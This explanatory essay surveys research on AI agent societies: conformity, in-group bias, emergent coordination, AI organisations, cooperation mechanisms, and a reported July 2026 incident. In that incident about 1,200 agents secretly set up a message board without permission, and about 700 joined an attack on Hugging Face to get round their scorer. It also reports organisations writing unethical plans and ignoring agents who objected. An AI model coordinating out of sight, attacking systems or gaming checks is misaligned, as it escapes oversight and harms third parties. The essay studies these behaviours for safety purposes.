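De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested agents without rewards, whereas the naming game rewards agents for matching. The researchers gave each of 50 agents one of two opposing opinions, such as "cats" and "dogs" or "globalism" and "nationalism". At each step, a randomly chosen agent saw a list of the others' opinions and had to state which one it supported. Agents had no memory and didn't see their own previous opinion. The researchers tested 100 pairs of opinions on nine models from 2024 and 2025, most of them small, and turned off extended reasoning or kept it to a minimum.

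Two forces explained almost all the choices. Let *m* be the share of agents supporting opinion A minus the share supporting B, so that it runs from −1 to 1. The probability that an agent picks A is then

*P*(*m*) = ½[1 + tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*))],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number *β* measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* measures the model's own bias, which is positive if it favours A. Physicists use the same equation for magnets, whose atoms tend to point the same way as one another while an outside field pulls them all in one direction.

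The table shows how likely the next agent is to pick A when *β* is 2, the model favours A, and only 5 of the 50 agents currently support A.

| | Weak bias (*h* = 0.1) | Strong bias (*h* = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| If opinion were evenly split | 60% | 83% |
| With 10% supporting A | 6% | 17% |

With the strong bias, 17% is more than A's current 10%, so A gains support. This weakens the majority for B, and A eventually wins. With the weak bias, 6% is less than 10%, so A loses support and the group stays with B, although its members would mostly pick A from an even split. A group can get stuck like this only if *β* is above 1 and the bias is smaller than

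√(1 − 1/*β*) − (1/*β*) artanh √(1 − 1/*β*),

which is about 0.27 when *β* is 2. De Marzo and colleagues checked this prediction by starting groups with 95% of the agents on the side the model disfavours. Whether the groups stayed there depended on the formula's boundary, as expected.

For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, more than 60% of the opinion pairs were in the range where groups can get stuck. The figure was about 60% for a small Gemini 2.5 model and 30% for GPT-5 mini. Gemma groups always returned to "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels", for example. They chose "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" from an even start, but could get stuck on "biological sex classification". Adding 35 agents that never changed their opinion moved a group of 50 from "gender self-identification" to "biological sex classification". The group stayed there after those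 agents left, so it had a kind of memory that its individual members lacked.

De Marzo and colleagues call such a group misaligned, meaning that it has departed from the opinion it would reach if it started evenly split. Alignment usually concerns what people want, and a group stuck on "dogs" isn't necessarily misaligned in that sense. But the same process could undo safety training, because an agent that gives a good answer alone may give a bad one when it sees that all the other agents have done so.

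The prompt probably exaggerates this danger, because it gave agents no information except other agents' opinions. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, asked 12 openly available models questions with right answers and showed them a unanimous wrong answer from seven peers. The models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3% of the time, or 6.7% when asked to reason step by step first.

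### Groups that exist only as labels

Soffer and colleagues also tested whether it matters who the peers are. In one version, the prompt assigned the model to Group Blue and labelled all seven peers either Blue or Green. In a second, the groups were AI systems and humans, and in a third, they were different families of models. The table averages the three versions, and its first row gives figures Soffer and colleagues cite from a 1990 experiment on people.

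| Rate of adopting a wrong answer | No groups | Own group agrees on it | Other group agrees on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32% | 58% | 8% |
| Models answering at once | 13.3% | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Models reasoning first | 6.7% | 8.1% | 5.6% |

The models showed the human pattern, but more weakly, and after the models reasoned, the average differences were small enough to be due to chance. The distrust of outsiders did not extend to human peers. Models adopted a wrong answer from humans 11.8% of the time, which was not clearly different from the rate without groups.

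In classic experiments, people are much less likely to follow a wrong majority when a single peer gives the right answer. But the models followed the majority more often, 21.4% of the time, when the majority belonged to their own group and the peer who gave the right answer belonged to the other group. One dissenting agent therefore can't be relied on to correct the others in a system of agents from several companies.

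One explanation for these effects is that language models imitate people, who write differently about "us" and "them". Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 56 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are". They reported that "we" sentences were 93% more likely to be positive than "they" sentences, and "they" sentences 115% more likely to be negative. In human text of the kind used to train such models, the figures were 68% and 69%.

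They then changed the training data to see whether it was the cause. After extra training on tweets by American partisans, a group of smaller models became much more biased, with figures of 361% and 550%. When the researchers removed the positive "we" sentences and negative "they" sentences from the tweets, GPT-2 ended up about as biased as before the extra training, or less. This is strong evidence that models pick up the bias from text. But a bias in how a model completes sentences doesn't show how an agent will treat its partners.

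Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested this on 15 OpenAI models, up to GPT-6 Astra, and three Claude models, so these results also cover current systems. Eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names played ten rounds. In each round, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Chen then tested each agent with and without the group labels and the record of earlier rounds.

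The label alone had a large effect when agents couldn't keep points for themselves. In that case, agents running on GPT-4.1 mini gave their own group about 6 points more than the other group. The boys in Tajfel's experiments also couldn't keep the money they gave away. When the agents could keep points, the label's effect fell to about 2 points, but seeing the record of earlier rounds added almost 4.

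Chen next replaced the record with invented ones. In one, each group had favoured its own members; in another, everyone had split the points equally; and in a third, the agent's own group had favoured the other group. The table shows, for four of the models, how many more points out of ten an agent then gave its own group.

| Model | Groups favoured themselves | Equal splits | Own group favoured the other |
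|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

Agents mostly copied what they had seen their group do, even when this meant favouring the other group. In the live rounds, every GPT-6 Astra agent opened with an equal split, so each saw only equal splits and continued them. Astra split the points equally 590 times out of 592, which made it seem impartial. Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model that copied generosity to the other group but largely refused to copy favouritism towards its own.

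Chen concludes that the agents conform to observed behaviour and don't acquire a group identity. Individual reputation also mattered. When a member of an agent's own group had been stingy to it and an outsider had been generous, the 11 stronger OpenAI models favoured the outsider, while the four smallest still favoured the insider. The exact numbers depend on the prompt's wording, and one rephrasing removed the effect of history on some of the weaker models.

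Conformity also predicts how agents respond to betrayal. Chen had two members of an agent's own group persecute it for five rounds while the others went along. Agents then said they identified less with their group than with the other one, and on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, at least 92% of agents gave up 3 of their 10 points to leave when they could join a neutral third group. An apology helped, but on most models a public reprimand from the rest of the group helped more. Chen takes this as support for conformity, since a reprimand shows what the group approves of. The support is weak, though, because a person who identified with a group would probably also care more about the group's verdict than about two offenders' apologies.

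An experimenter could separate conformity from identification by giving AI agents the choice between several tens and one nine that was used to test team reasoning in people. A team reasoner would pick the nine without seeing anyone else do so. None of Chen's tests requires the agents to work out a joint plan like this.

### Groups whose members play different parts

When a population agrees on a letter or an opinion, its agents all do the same thing. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, chose a task in which doing the same thing tends to fail. Ten agents each guess a whole number, and their guesses must add up to a hidden target. They can't communicate, don't know how many others there are, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 505, the total is too high when all ten guess 51 (510) and too low when all ten guess 50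 (500). Ten identical agents can alternate between these guesses forever, but they would succeed if five guessed 51 and five guessed 50.

Riedl used measures from information theory to distinguish a group with complementary members from agents that merely act alike. For example, two agents might each guess high or low at random, with the next total too high if their guesses differ and too low if they match. Neither guess alone would help predict whether the next total is too high or too low, but the two together would determine it. Information available only from the members together is called synergy. If the two agents always made the same guess and it determined the next total, either agent's guess would be enough to predict the result. This overlap is called redundancy.

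One of Riedl's tests compares how well the whole group predicts its own future with how well its members do individually:

*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁)

*V* is the group's error, *Xₖ* is agent *k*'s guess, and *I* measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the example where the agents guess independently, the group's error provides one bit about the next total and each guess provides none, so *S* is 1. For the agents that always guess alike, *S* is 1 − 2 = −1. Riedl compared the real scores with scores from shuffled data. To remove any real coordination, he mixed up which agent had made which guess or shifted the agents' guesses in time.

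He ran 200 groups of agents under each of three conditions, using GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. In the first, the agents received only the rules of the game. In the second, each agent also received a persona, with details such as an occupation and a personality. The third kept the personas and added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

| | Rules only | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
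|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy across all groups | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Differences between agents | Least | More | Most |
| Three agents' guesses jointly predict the group's next error | No | No | Yes |

The last row suggests that only the agents told to think about one another settled into a stable pattern related to the goal. However, the three conditions had similar success rates. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better, which makes sense if a group needs both a common aim and different roles. Riedl cautions that the causes of success are hard to separate from its effects, because synergy and redundancy develop during the same games in which the groups succeed or fail.

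The evidence for synergy in any one group is also weak. Only about 3.5% of the groups individually passed the test above at the 5% level, no more than expected by chance, though the pooled results were highly significant. Three other models gave similar results, but the small Llama 3.1 8B usually did not stop going back and forth.

In this game, unlike the naming game, shared training makes coordination harder, because copies of one model with the same prompt tend to adjust in the same direction. Personas help make them different. The experimenter supplied the personas and the instruction to consider the others, so the resulting division of labour was partly his work.

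Riedl says that synergy describes how parts relate to a whole, doesn't imply sophisticated thought, and occurs in much simpler systems. Synergy also doesn't show that a group has a goal. Like the ball in the bowl, a Llama 3.1 population can end up on M from different starting points without having a goal. Riedl's guessing groups are better candidates for having one, because their members play different parts in reaching a target. To apply the causal test of Jørgensen and colleagues, an experimenter could change how the game rewards the group, or replace a member with one that always guesses 80. The experimenter would then check whether the other members change their strategies as a single agent seeking the target would.

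## Experiments on cooperation and alignment in AI organisations

Riedl's agents had to hit one target together, but they couldn't communicate and had no assigned roles. Companies that use teams of AI agents usually give the agents different roles and a way to communicate. An AI organisation is a team of this kind that works towards a common goal. Developers mostly train and test language models one at a time, so it matters whether an organisation of well-behaved agents also behaves well.

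### A consultancy and a software team

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to AI organisations running on the same model. The study came mainly from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

In ten of the tasks, a client asked an AI consultancy for a business plan. Each task was based on a type of conduct that an American federal agency had penalised. In one, a bank wants more profit from consumer lending and mentions that its most profitable customers are often low-income households and minority communities, who refinance their loans and pay late fees. The organisation's agents worked as managers, specialists and interns and emailed one another. A "communication director" wrote the final proposal. The single agent got a list of the same roles and was told to simulate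 their discussion before writing its proposal.

The other two tasks went to a software team, in which a project manager divided the work among coding agents who approved one another's code. One task was to recommend 50 news articles from a collection in which false articles tend to get more views. The other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

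The researchers scored the software by running it. Seven language models graded each of the consultancy's proposals from 1 to 7 on both business value and ethics. The ethics rubric came from Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave, so "misaligned" means departing from Anthropic's specification, which may differ from what the people affected would want.

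With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better than single agents on business goals but scored 2.92 points lower on ethics. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earns almost full marks for ethics, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. In one run of the bank task, the single agent declined to target vulnerable people and offered a plan to improve customers' finances, which scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business. An organisation proposed looking for customers in areas where households earn less than $45,000 and preparing documents to defend the practice to regulators. It scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

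Human raters also scored single agents higher than organisations. They judged 74 proposals without knowing which system had written them, and were told to consider what each plan would do and ignore how politely it was worded. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents 0.72 and organisations 0.38, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the model graders. Only one person rated each proposal, so the study couldn't measure how much raters agreed.

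The tasks link the business and ethics scores. In the software tasks, no solution can fully satisfy both goals, and a proposal loses marks on the business rubric if it replaces the client's problem with a more ethical one. An organisation could therefore score worse on ethics just because it was better at doing what the client asked. That would still be a reason to worry about deploying it, but it would be a different problem from agents corrupting one another.

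### How the organisations lost sight of ethics

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and found two patterns, one of which comes from dividing the work. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents who only had to search the web or project revenues did so without asking what the plan was for. When the manager left a constraint out of a subtask, it tended to disappear.

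In one run of the news task, an agent wrote in the documentation that the system should minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that put the articles with the highest misinformation scores first. False articles made up 88% of the recommendations, compared with 20% for the single agent. The request had set a limit of 5%, so the organisation also failed at its assignment, and a coordination error explains this better than a bad goal. The case is also a problem for treating the organisation as one agent, because someone who predicted its behaviour from its stated goal would have expected the opposite of what it did.

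Objections also didn't spread. Consultancy agents ignored emails that raised ethical concerns and then stopped writing to the agents who had sent them, so the final proposal drew mainly on those who had cooperated. In the software team, reviewers often ran the existing tests and approved the code. One agent had designed a fairly balanced ranking method but still approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation. Others added caveats to a harmful suggestion instead of rejecting it.

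These explanations are plausible, but reading transcripts can't establish them. A direct test would be to give every agent the full request, or require the final author to answer each objection, and check whether the gap closes. The paper's introduction says that simple reviews did not close it, but the paper reports no results for those experiments. The software team already had peer approval, which evidently wasn't enough to close the gap.

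### Results for other models and structures

Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 AI agents, including hierarchies, flat groups and groups in which everyone reported to a hub. The structure made little difference. The share of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered more, and adding even a few lowered the ethics score without a proportionate gain in business value.

The choice of model made a large difference. The table shows how much the organisation's ethics score differed from the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

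| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |

With the newer model, the gap between single agents and organisations almost vanished in two settings. In the news task, both behaved better than before, but the gap stayed the same. In the consultancy task, a few Opus 4.5 organisations were exceptions to the average and still wrote very unethical proposals about an election and a car plant.

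Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps about as large as Opus 4.1's. OpenAI's models did not show a general gap, partly because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone, and GPT-5 mini often failed to send emails in the right format, so its organisations barely functioned. Under a rubric based on OpenAI's specification, gaps appeared in only some scenarios, and the largest was 1.4 points in the bank task.

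All five models date from 2025, and later work shows that the problem isn't confined to Claude. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-5 fully carried out 22.5% of a set of hazardous tasks when it worked alone, but 61.2% when it took orders from a more permissive model. This supports the idea that agents comply with a colleague's request when they would refuse a user's. However, GPT-5 had a less cautious partner as well as a different role, whereas the agents in an Opus 4.1 organisation all ran on the same model. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), which follows up the Anthropic study, warns that a difference between a single agent and a team on one task doesn't reliably predict how teams will behave on other tasks.

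### What it means that alignment does not compose

Shen and colleagues conclude that alignment "does not compose by default". A property composes if a whole has it whenever all its parts do. Lightness doesn't compose, because a wall of light bricks may be heavy. List and Pettit's theorem shows that consistency doesn't either, since consistent judges can make an inconsistent court.

One realistic case is enough to show that good members don't guarantee a good group, and the study provides several. These cases don't show that groups are usually worse than their members. Opus 4.5 organisations behaved nearly as well as single agents in most settings, and Shen and colleagues allow that some designs might do better than a single agent. Anyone who deploys an organisation therefore has to test it as a whole.

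The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says that a group can lack safety properties that all its members have, such as being open to correction, and can have dangerous abilities that none of them has. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, adds that the same problem can arise among organisations. If every bank's AI organisation behaved well and gave the same prudent advice to sell, together they might still cause a crash. This is a good argument against expecting any single test to settle whether AI is safe. But it gives no reason to stop testing AI organisations, because it applies equally to human institutions, which also have to be watched as circumstances change.

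### Mechanisms for agents with different goals

The agents in Shen and colleagues' organisations shared a goal. Agents that work for different users often don't, and they then face social dilemmas. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used four games to compare several ways to sustain cooperation among six AI systems, each instructed to maximise its own points.

- In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.
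- In the traveller's dilemma, each player names a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but the player who named it gets a bonus of $2 and the other loses $2. Undercutting a partner who says $5 by naming $4 therefore pays $6.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides, at the same time, whether to share the returns.
- In the public goods game, each of three players keeps one unit or contributes it. A contribution grows by half and is split three ways, so the contributor gets back only half a unit.

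Without any mechanism, the recent models defected nearly every time. Only GPT-4o, an older model, cooperated in about half of its decisions, though less often in the public goods game. Tewolde and colleagues then tried four kinds of mechanism.

*Repetition* keeps the same players together, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects gains 1 in that round. If her partner then defects in every later round, she loses 1 in each, and she can expect four such rounds.

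*Reputation* gives players new partners every round and shows them each partner's recent record. A second version also shows the records of the partner's past partners.

*Mediation* lets players delegate their decision to a program whose rules everyone knows. For example, the program could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then never leaves a player worse off than choosing for themselves, whatever the other player does.

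*Contracts* attach payments to actions. For example, a contract might require anyone who defects to pay the other player 2. Defecting then earns 1 and cooperating earns 2, whatever the other player does, so even a selfish player cooperates.

The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. In the table below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The Gemini column shows the version that reasons before answering, and the average also includes a version that doesn't.

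| Mechanism | Average | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.14 | −0.13 | 0.09 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Reputation, with past partners | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
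| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.78 |

Contracts worked best on average, but some models gained more than others. Gemini earned more than full cooperation would have paid, which is possible because contracts move points between players. Claude did worse, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice". Mediation worked well for the stronger models, while GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate.

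These differences are surprising in theory. Tewolde and colleagues prove that rational players can sustain cooperation under repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation, as long as repeated games are likely enough to continue. But universal defection is also stable, so the theorem doesn't determine which outcome players will reach. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that a contract makes the new incentives explicit, whereas with reputation an agent has to work out what a record implies. He also stresses that the ranking applies to these particular versions of the mechanisms, and that reputation might work better if the agents could first agree on how to judge a record.

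Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever model earned more. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o died out and the average fell to 0.02. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the average rose to 0.99 or more. Selection among individuals reduced cooperation within the groups described by the Price equation, but here it favours cooperation because the mechanism changes which behaviour earns more. The simulation replaces models that do badly under a mechanism rather than teaching them to do better.

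### Cooperation between similar agents

Many AI agents run on the same model or on models with similar training, which suggests another reason to cooperate. If one agent cooperates, its partner probably will too. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Causal decision theory counts only what the act brings about, and one agent's choice to cooperate doesn't cause its partner to do so.

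Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar they were to their partner, from 0 to 100%, before a single prisoner's dilemma. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, switching to full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, often explaining that it couldn't control its partner. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity but never at 100%, and GPT-4o chose more or less at random.

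A simple model explains why there should be a threshold. Suppose both players are set to defect, which would give each a payoff of 1. If one switches to cooperation, the other also switches with probability *b*, so the first player's expected payoff is 2*b*. Switching is therefore better if *b* is more than one half. This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, because cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, giving *b* × 2 > 1. But *b* measures how likely the partner is to make the same choice, whereas Hamilton's *r* measures shared genes and explains help that is never returned. The agents' written reasoning fits this selfish interpretation. They often mentioned their own payoffs, seldom mentioned the welfare of both players, and showed little sign of team reasoning.

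A weakness of this mechanism is that agents accept poor evidence of similarity. Kundu and colleagues told them that the similarity score came from one of ten tests, two of which were coin tosses and die rolls. Of the five models in this part of the study, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 treated the random scores as irrelevant, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. People can make a similar mistake. In research cited by Kundu and colleagues, participants were more helpful to a stranger who seemed to share their birthday.

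Agents also overestimated their similarity when they judged it themselves. On a hard exam, the models' answers differed so much that almost all of them defected when similarity scores were based on agreement. When each model instead read another's answers and reasoning and rated the similarity, the ratings were high and the models often cooperated. The average payoff rose from 1.02 to 1.62, where 2 is the payoff for full cooperation. But this cooperation relies on a belief that the evidence doesn't support, and an agent that realised this could exploit the others.

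### Cooperation learned by trial and error

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. One version learned only from reward, while the other also learned to predict how a game would continue. Selfish learners usually end up defecting in this game, but both versions learned to cooperate when they played half their games against each other and half against simple programs with randomly chosen rules. They were not told which kind of partner they faced.

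Both parts of this condition mattered. Networks ended up defecting if they trained only against another learner or if they knew from the start whom they were playing. Weis and colleagues explain the difference in three steps and tested each step separately.

1. A network that meets many unknown partners learns to work out a partner's strategy during the game and adapt to it.
2. This makes it exploitable. A second network learned to extort the first, by playing so that the first did better to cooperate although the second took most of the gains.
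3. When two extorting networks met, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and further training reinforced the change.

Cooperation here arises from attempts at exploitation, without goodwill or a sense of being a group. The result held in ten repetitions, but only for small networks in one two-player game. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that a trained language model could steer another's learning towards mutual benefit or towards being exploited. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes training intended to produce mutual benefit without exploitation.

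### Comparison with human groups

Around half of people cooperate in a single anonymous prisoner's dilemma, while recent models told to maximise their points almost never do. The instruction probably explains some of the difference, since experimenters don't normally give it to people. It also makes these agents depend more than people do on the rules around them.

Repeated interaction helps both people and AI agents cooperate. Reputation matters a great deal among people in a village, but it did little for the agents in CoopEval. They cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record, which gives agents no reason to build a good reputation. Reputation also worked slightly better when another round was less likely, although a record should matter less then. The agents don't seem to have cooperated in order to earn a good reputation for later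 rounds.

With contracts and mediators, the program saw every action and enforced every agreement, an advantage human groups rarely have. Nobody had to give anything up to punish a cheat, so cooperation didn't depend on anyone being angry enough to do it. Under a contract like the one above, the penalty went to the other player, who therefore gained from enforcement, as Törbel's official does. Outside a game, someone would have to check whether an agent had done what it promised. A contract between two coding agents, for example, is only as reliable as the tests that check their code. The agents also voted on the rules, but Tewolde and colleagues did not compare this with rules imposed from outside, so we can't tell from the experiment whether having a say made the agents more cooperative.

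The mining villagers protected their common effort by shutting out men who had broken the strike. The AI consultancy's agents also kept their common effort going by cutting off colleagues, but those colleagues had objected to a plan that would harm people. Better cooperation can therefore make an organisation less aligned. Contracts can also enable harmful cooperation, since two agents selling the same product could use one to keep their prices high. Tewolde and his colleagues are now studying whether mechanisms that help agents cooperate also help them collude against third parties.

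## Records of AI agents organising themselves outside controlled experiments

In CoopEval, researchers chose the games, payoffs and mechanisms. Several records from 2026 describe AI agents interacting in ways nobody had planned, over days or weeks and often in large numbers. Nobody varied one condition while holding the others fixed, so these records are better evidence of what the agents did than of why they did it.

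### How the agents organised in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents cybersecurity tasks and intended each agent to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared board, and they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents did not have permission to communicate with one another or to attack the company.

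The main public account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. About 95% of the agents ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks that were impossible as set, so they shared an interest in learning how the automatic scoring worked and passing some other way.

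One agent opened the board to ask for help. About ten hours later, it gave its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. While the newcomer was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and agents that accepted its assignments often delegated parts of them. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had received work that traced back to the newcomer. But other agents coordinated the attack and divided it into "lanes".

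The agents also developed conventions. They marked some resources as having an "owner", wrote HOLD to ask others to wait and wrote VETO to block a plan. In one team, a file that only agent B was supposed to write disappeared while B wasn't responding. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It found a precedent for stepping in, announced a countdown and restored the file when no veto came. B later thanked it. In another case, an agent gave others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan and went ahead when none did.

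Different agents seem to have invented some of the same conventions independently. On 9 July an agent set up a personal mailbox, which nobody used. Five hours later, a different agent set one up because the board's main list had grown too long, apparently without knowing of the first. The earliest clear case of copying came about eight hours later. Agents running on the same model may therefore arrive at the same convention without influencing one another, because they respond to the same problem in similar ways. By 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, some had begun to sign messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents posted the keys needed to check their signatures. Signatures made individual agents easier to recognise, which also matters for reputation in human groups.

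### Appeals to the collective

Some agents took part in experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing but would give the others information. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent, KAM1196A, promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. Another agent told it to honour its commitment. KAM1196A had earlier written, "We should obey collective", and it reasoned that the total benefit justified the sacrifice. METR did not confirm that KAM1196A went through with the experiment.

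This reasoning resembles team reasoning, but the sacrifices were often small. Many volunteers had almost run out of budget or believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so even slight concern for the others would have been enough to make them volunteer. An agent that first proposed one kind of experiment cancelled its own version because it thought the risk to its task outweighed what the others would learn. One agent gave in to pressure with a very large budget left, but it wrote that its own prospects might already be close to zero.

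METR also had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Carry out an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| Help peers or strengthen the collective | 21 |

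Most agents therefore had a reason to join that concerned their own tasks. METR noticed no free riding on the board, but an agent lost little by sharing a discovery, and one agent passing didn't stop another from passing. In CoopEval, by contrast, agents were instructed to maximise their points and lost points by cooperating. An OpenAI researcher said that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted requests from strangers. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

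The reasons an agent writes down may not be what caused its behaviour. METR also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, and warns that the model often adopted the agents' viewpoint and may have exaggerated how well they coordinated.

### Dissent and non-participation

Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One agent called it malicious and stayed out. Another avoided disrupting Hugging Face's running machines but otherwise continued. A third wanted to email the owner of a private dataset but worried that this would be manipulative, so it asked the other agents for consent or a veto, although it could have stopped and told a person. METR reports that ethical concerns stopped the agents from pursuing the idea. In the AI consultancy that Shen and colleagues studied, by contrast, agents ignored colleagues who objected.

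About 500 agents used the board without joining the attack, but that doesn't mean they were all dissenters. Most had probably stopped running or had not yet arrived when the attack began. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours by then, over 90% joined. Tens of thousands of other agents never posted. METR's analysis covers only agents that took part in the board, so it can't show how many of these never found it and how many found it and kept away.

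### Was the board a group agent?

Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, distinguishes the message board, which only stored messages, from "the Board", the social order the agents built by using it. He points out that nobody designed the Board, that it outlasted individual agents, and that it had distinct roles. Other agents treated instructions from those in these roles as reasons to act. He calls this structure self-transcendence, in which members create an order together and then encounter it as a constraint from outside. Queues and markets work similarly.

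Grinbaum does not claim that the Board met all the conditions for corporate agency. Its membership kept changing, and it had no unified decision procedure and no institution through which anyone could hold it responsible. Comparing the record with List and Pettit's conditions for group agency supports this caution.

| Condition | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Agents pooled reports about unexplained restarts and dropped a theory when counterexamples arrived | Some kept acting on forecasts of restarts that proved wrong |
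| Goals | Large projects aimed at getting around the scorer | Each agent also had its own task, and some worked only on that |
| Capacity to act | Hundreds of agents switched to the attack within hours | No procedure committed the whole board to a plan |
| Consistency | Owners, holds and vetoes settled some conflicts | Agents sometimes ignored holds and undid one another's work |

The agents' most important shared belief was that the scorer would read their records to check how they had obtained an answer. This was false, because OpenAI had not set up the scorer to do so. We can predict much of what the board did by treating it as one agent with this belief. But each agent could have got the belief from the published paper about the test, so we can predict almost as much by treating the agents separately, like the runners in Searle's park. Pettit's company was different because its decision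 went against every employee's own conclusion.

The team that restored the missing file is a better candidate for a group agent, though a much smaller one. Its members had a common project, a rule about who could act, and a way to make exceptions. Someone who knew its rules and precedents could have predicted that it would restore the file after a warning. A single episode doesn't show that the team would have behaved as consistently in other situations.

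An accident on 12 July came close to the kind of intervention that Jørgensen and colleagues' causal test requires. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. The attack slowed, and on 13 July the remaining agents, with a different coordinator, turned to another target. The attack may have slowed because the group depended on its coordinators, or because the group was giving up on a project that had produced little useful information, as a single agent would. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to remove the coordinators from some groups and not from others.

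Grinbaum adds that people find such a record easier to understand as a story about one protagonist. Within days, reporters were writing of a "swarm" and a "hive mind". He expects later accounts to invent a founding scene, like the one in an ancient Jewish text where fallen angels swear an oath on Mount Hermon to carry out a common plan. The board's first message, the request for help, would be an obvious choice, though agents had opened a less popular board about five hours earlier. His warning also applies to the worry about unintended larger agents, because a vivid story can make a loose group look like a single agent.

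### Moltbook and the appearance of a shared culture

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Agents post, comment, vote and join communities, while people mostly watch. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents. For *Form Without Function* (2026), Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts by about 120,000 agents, and 6.7 million comments, over 40 days.

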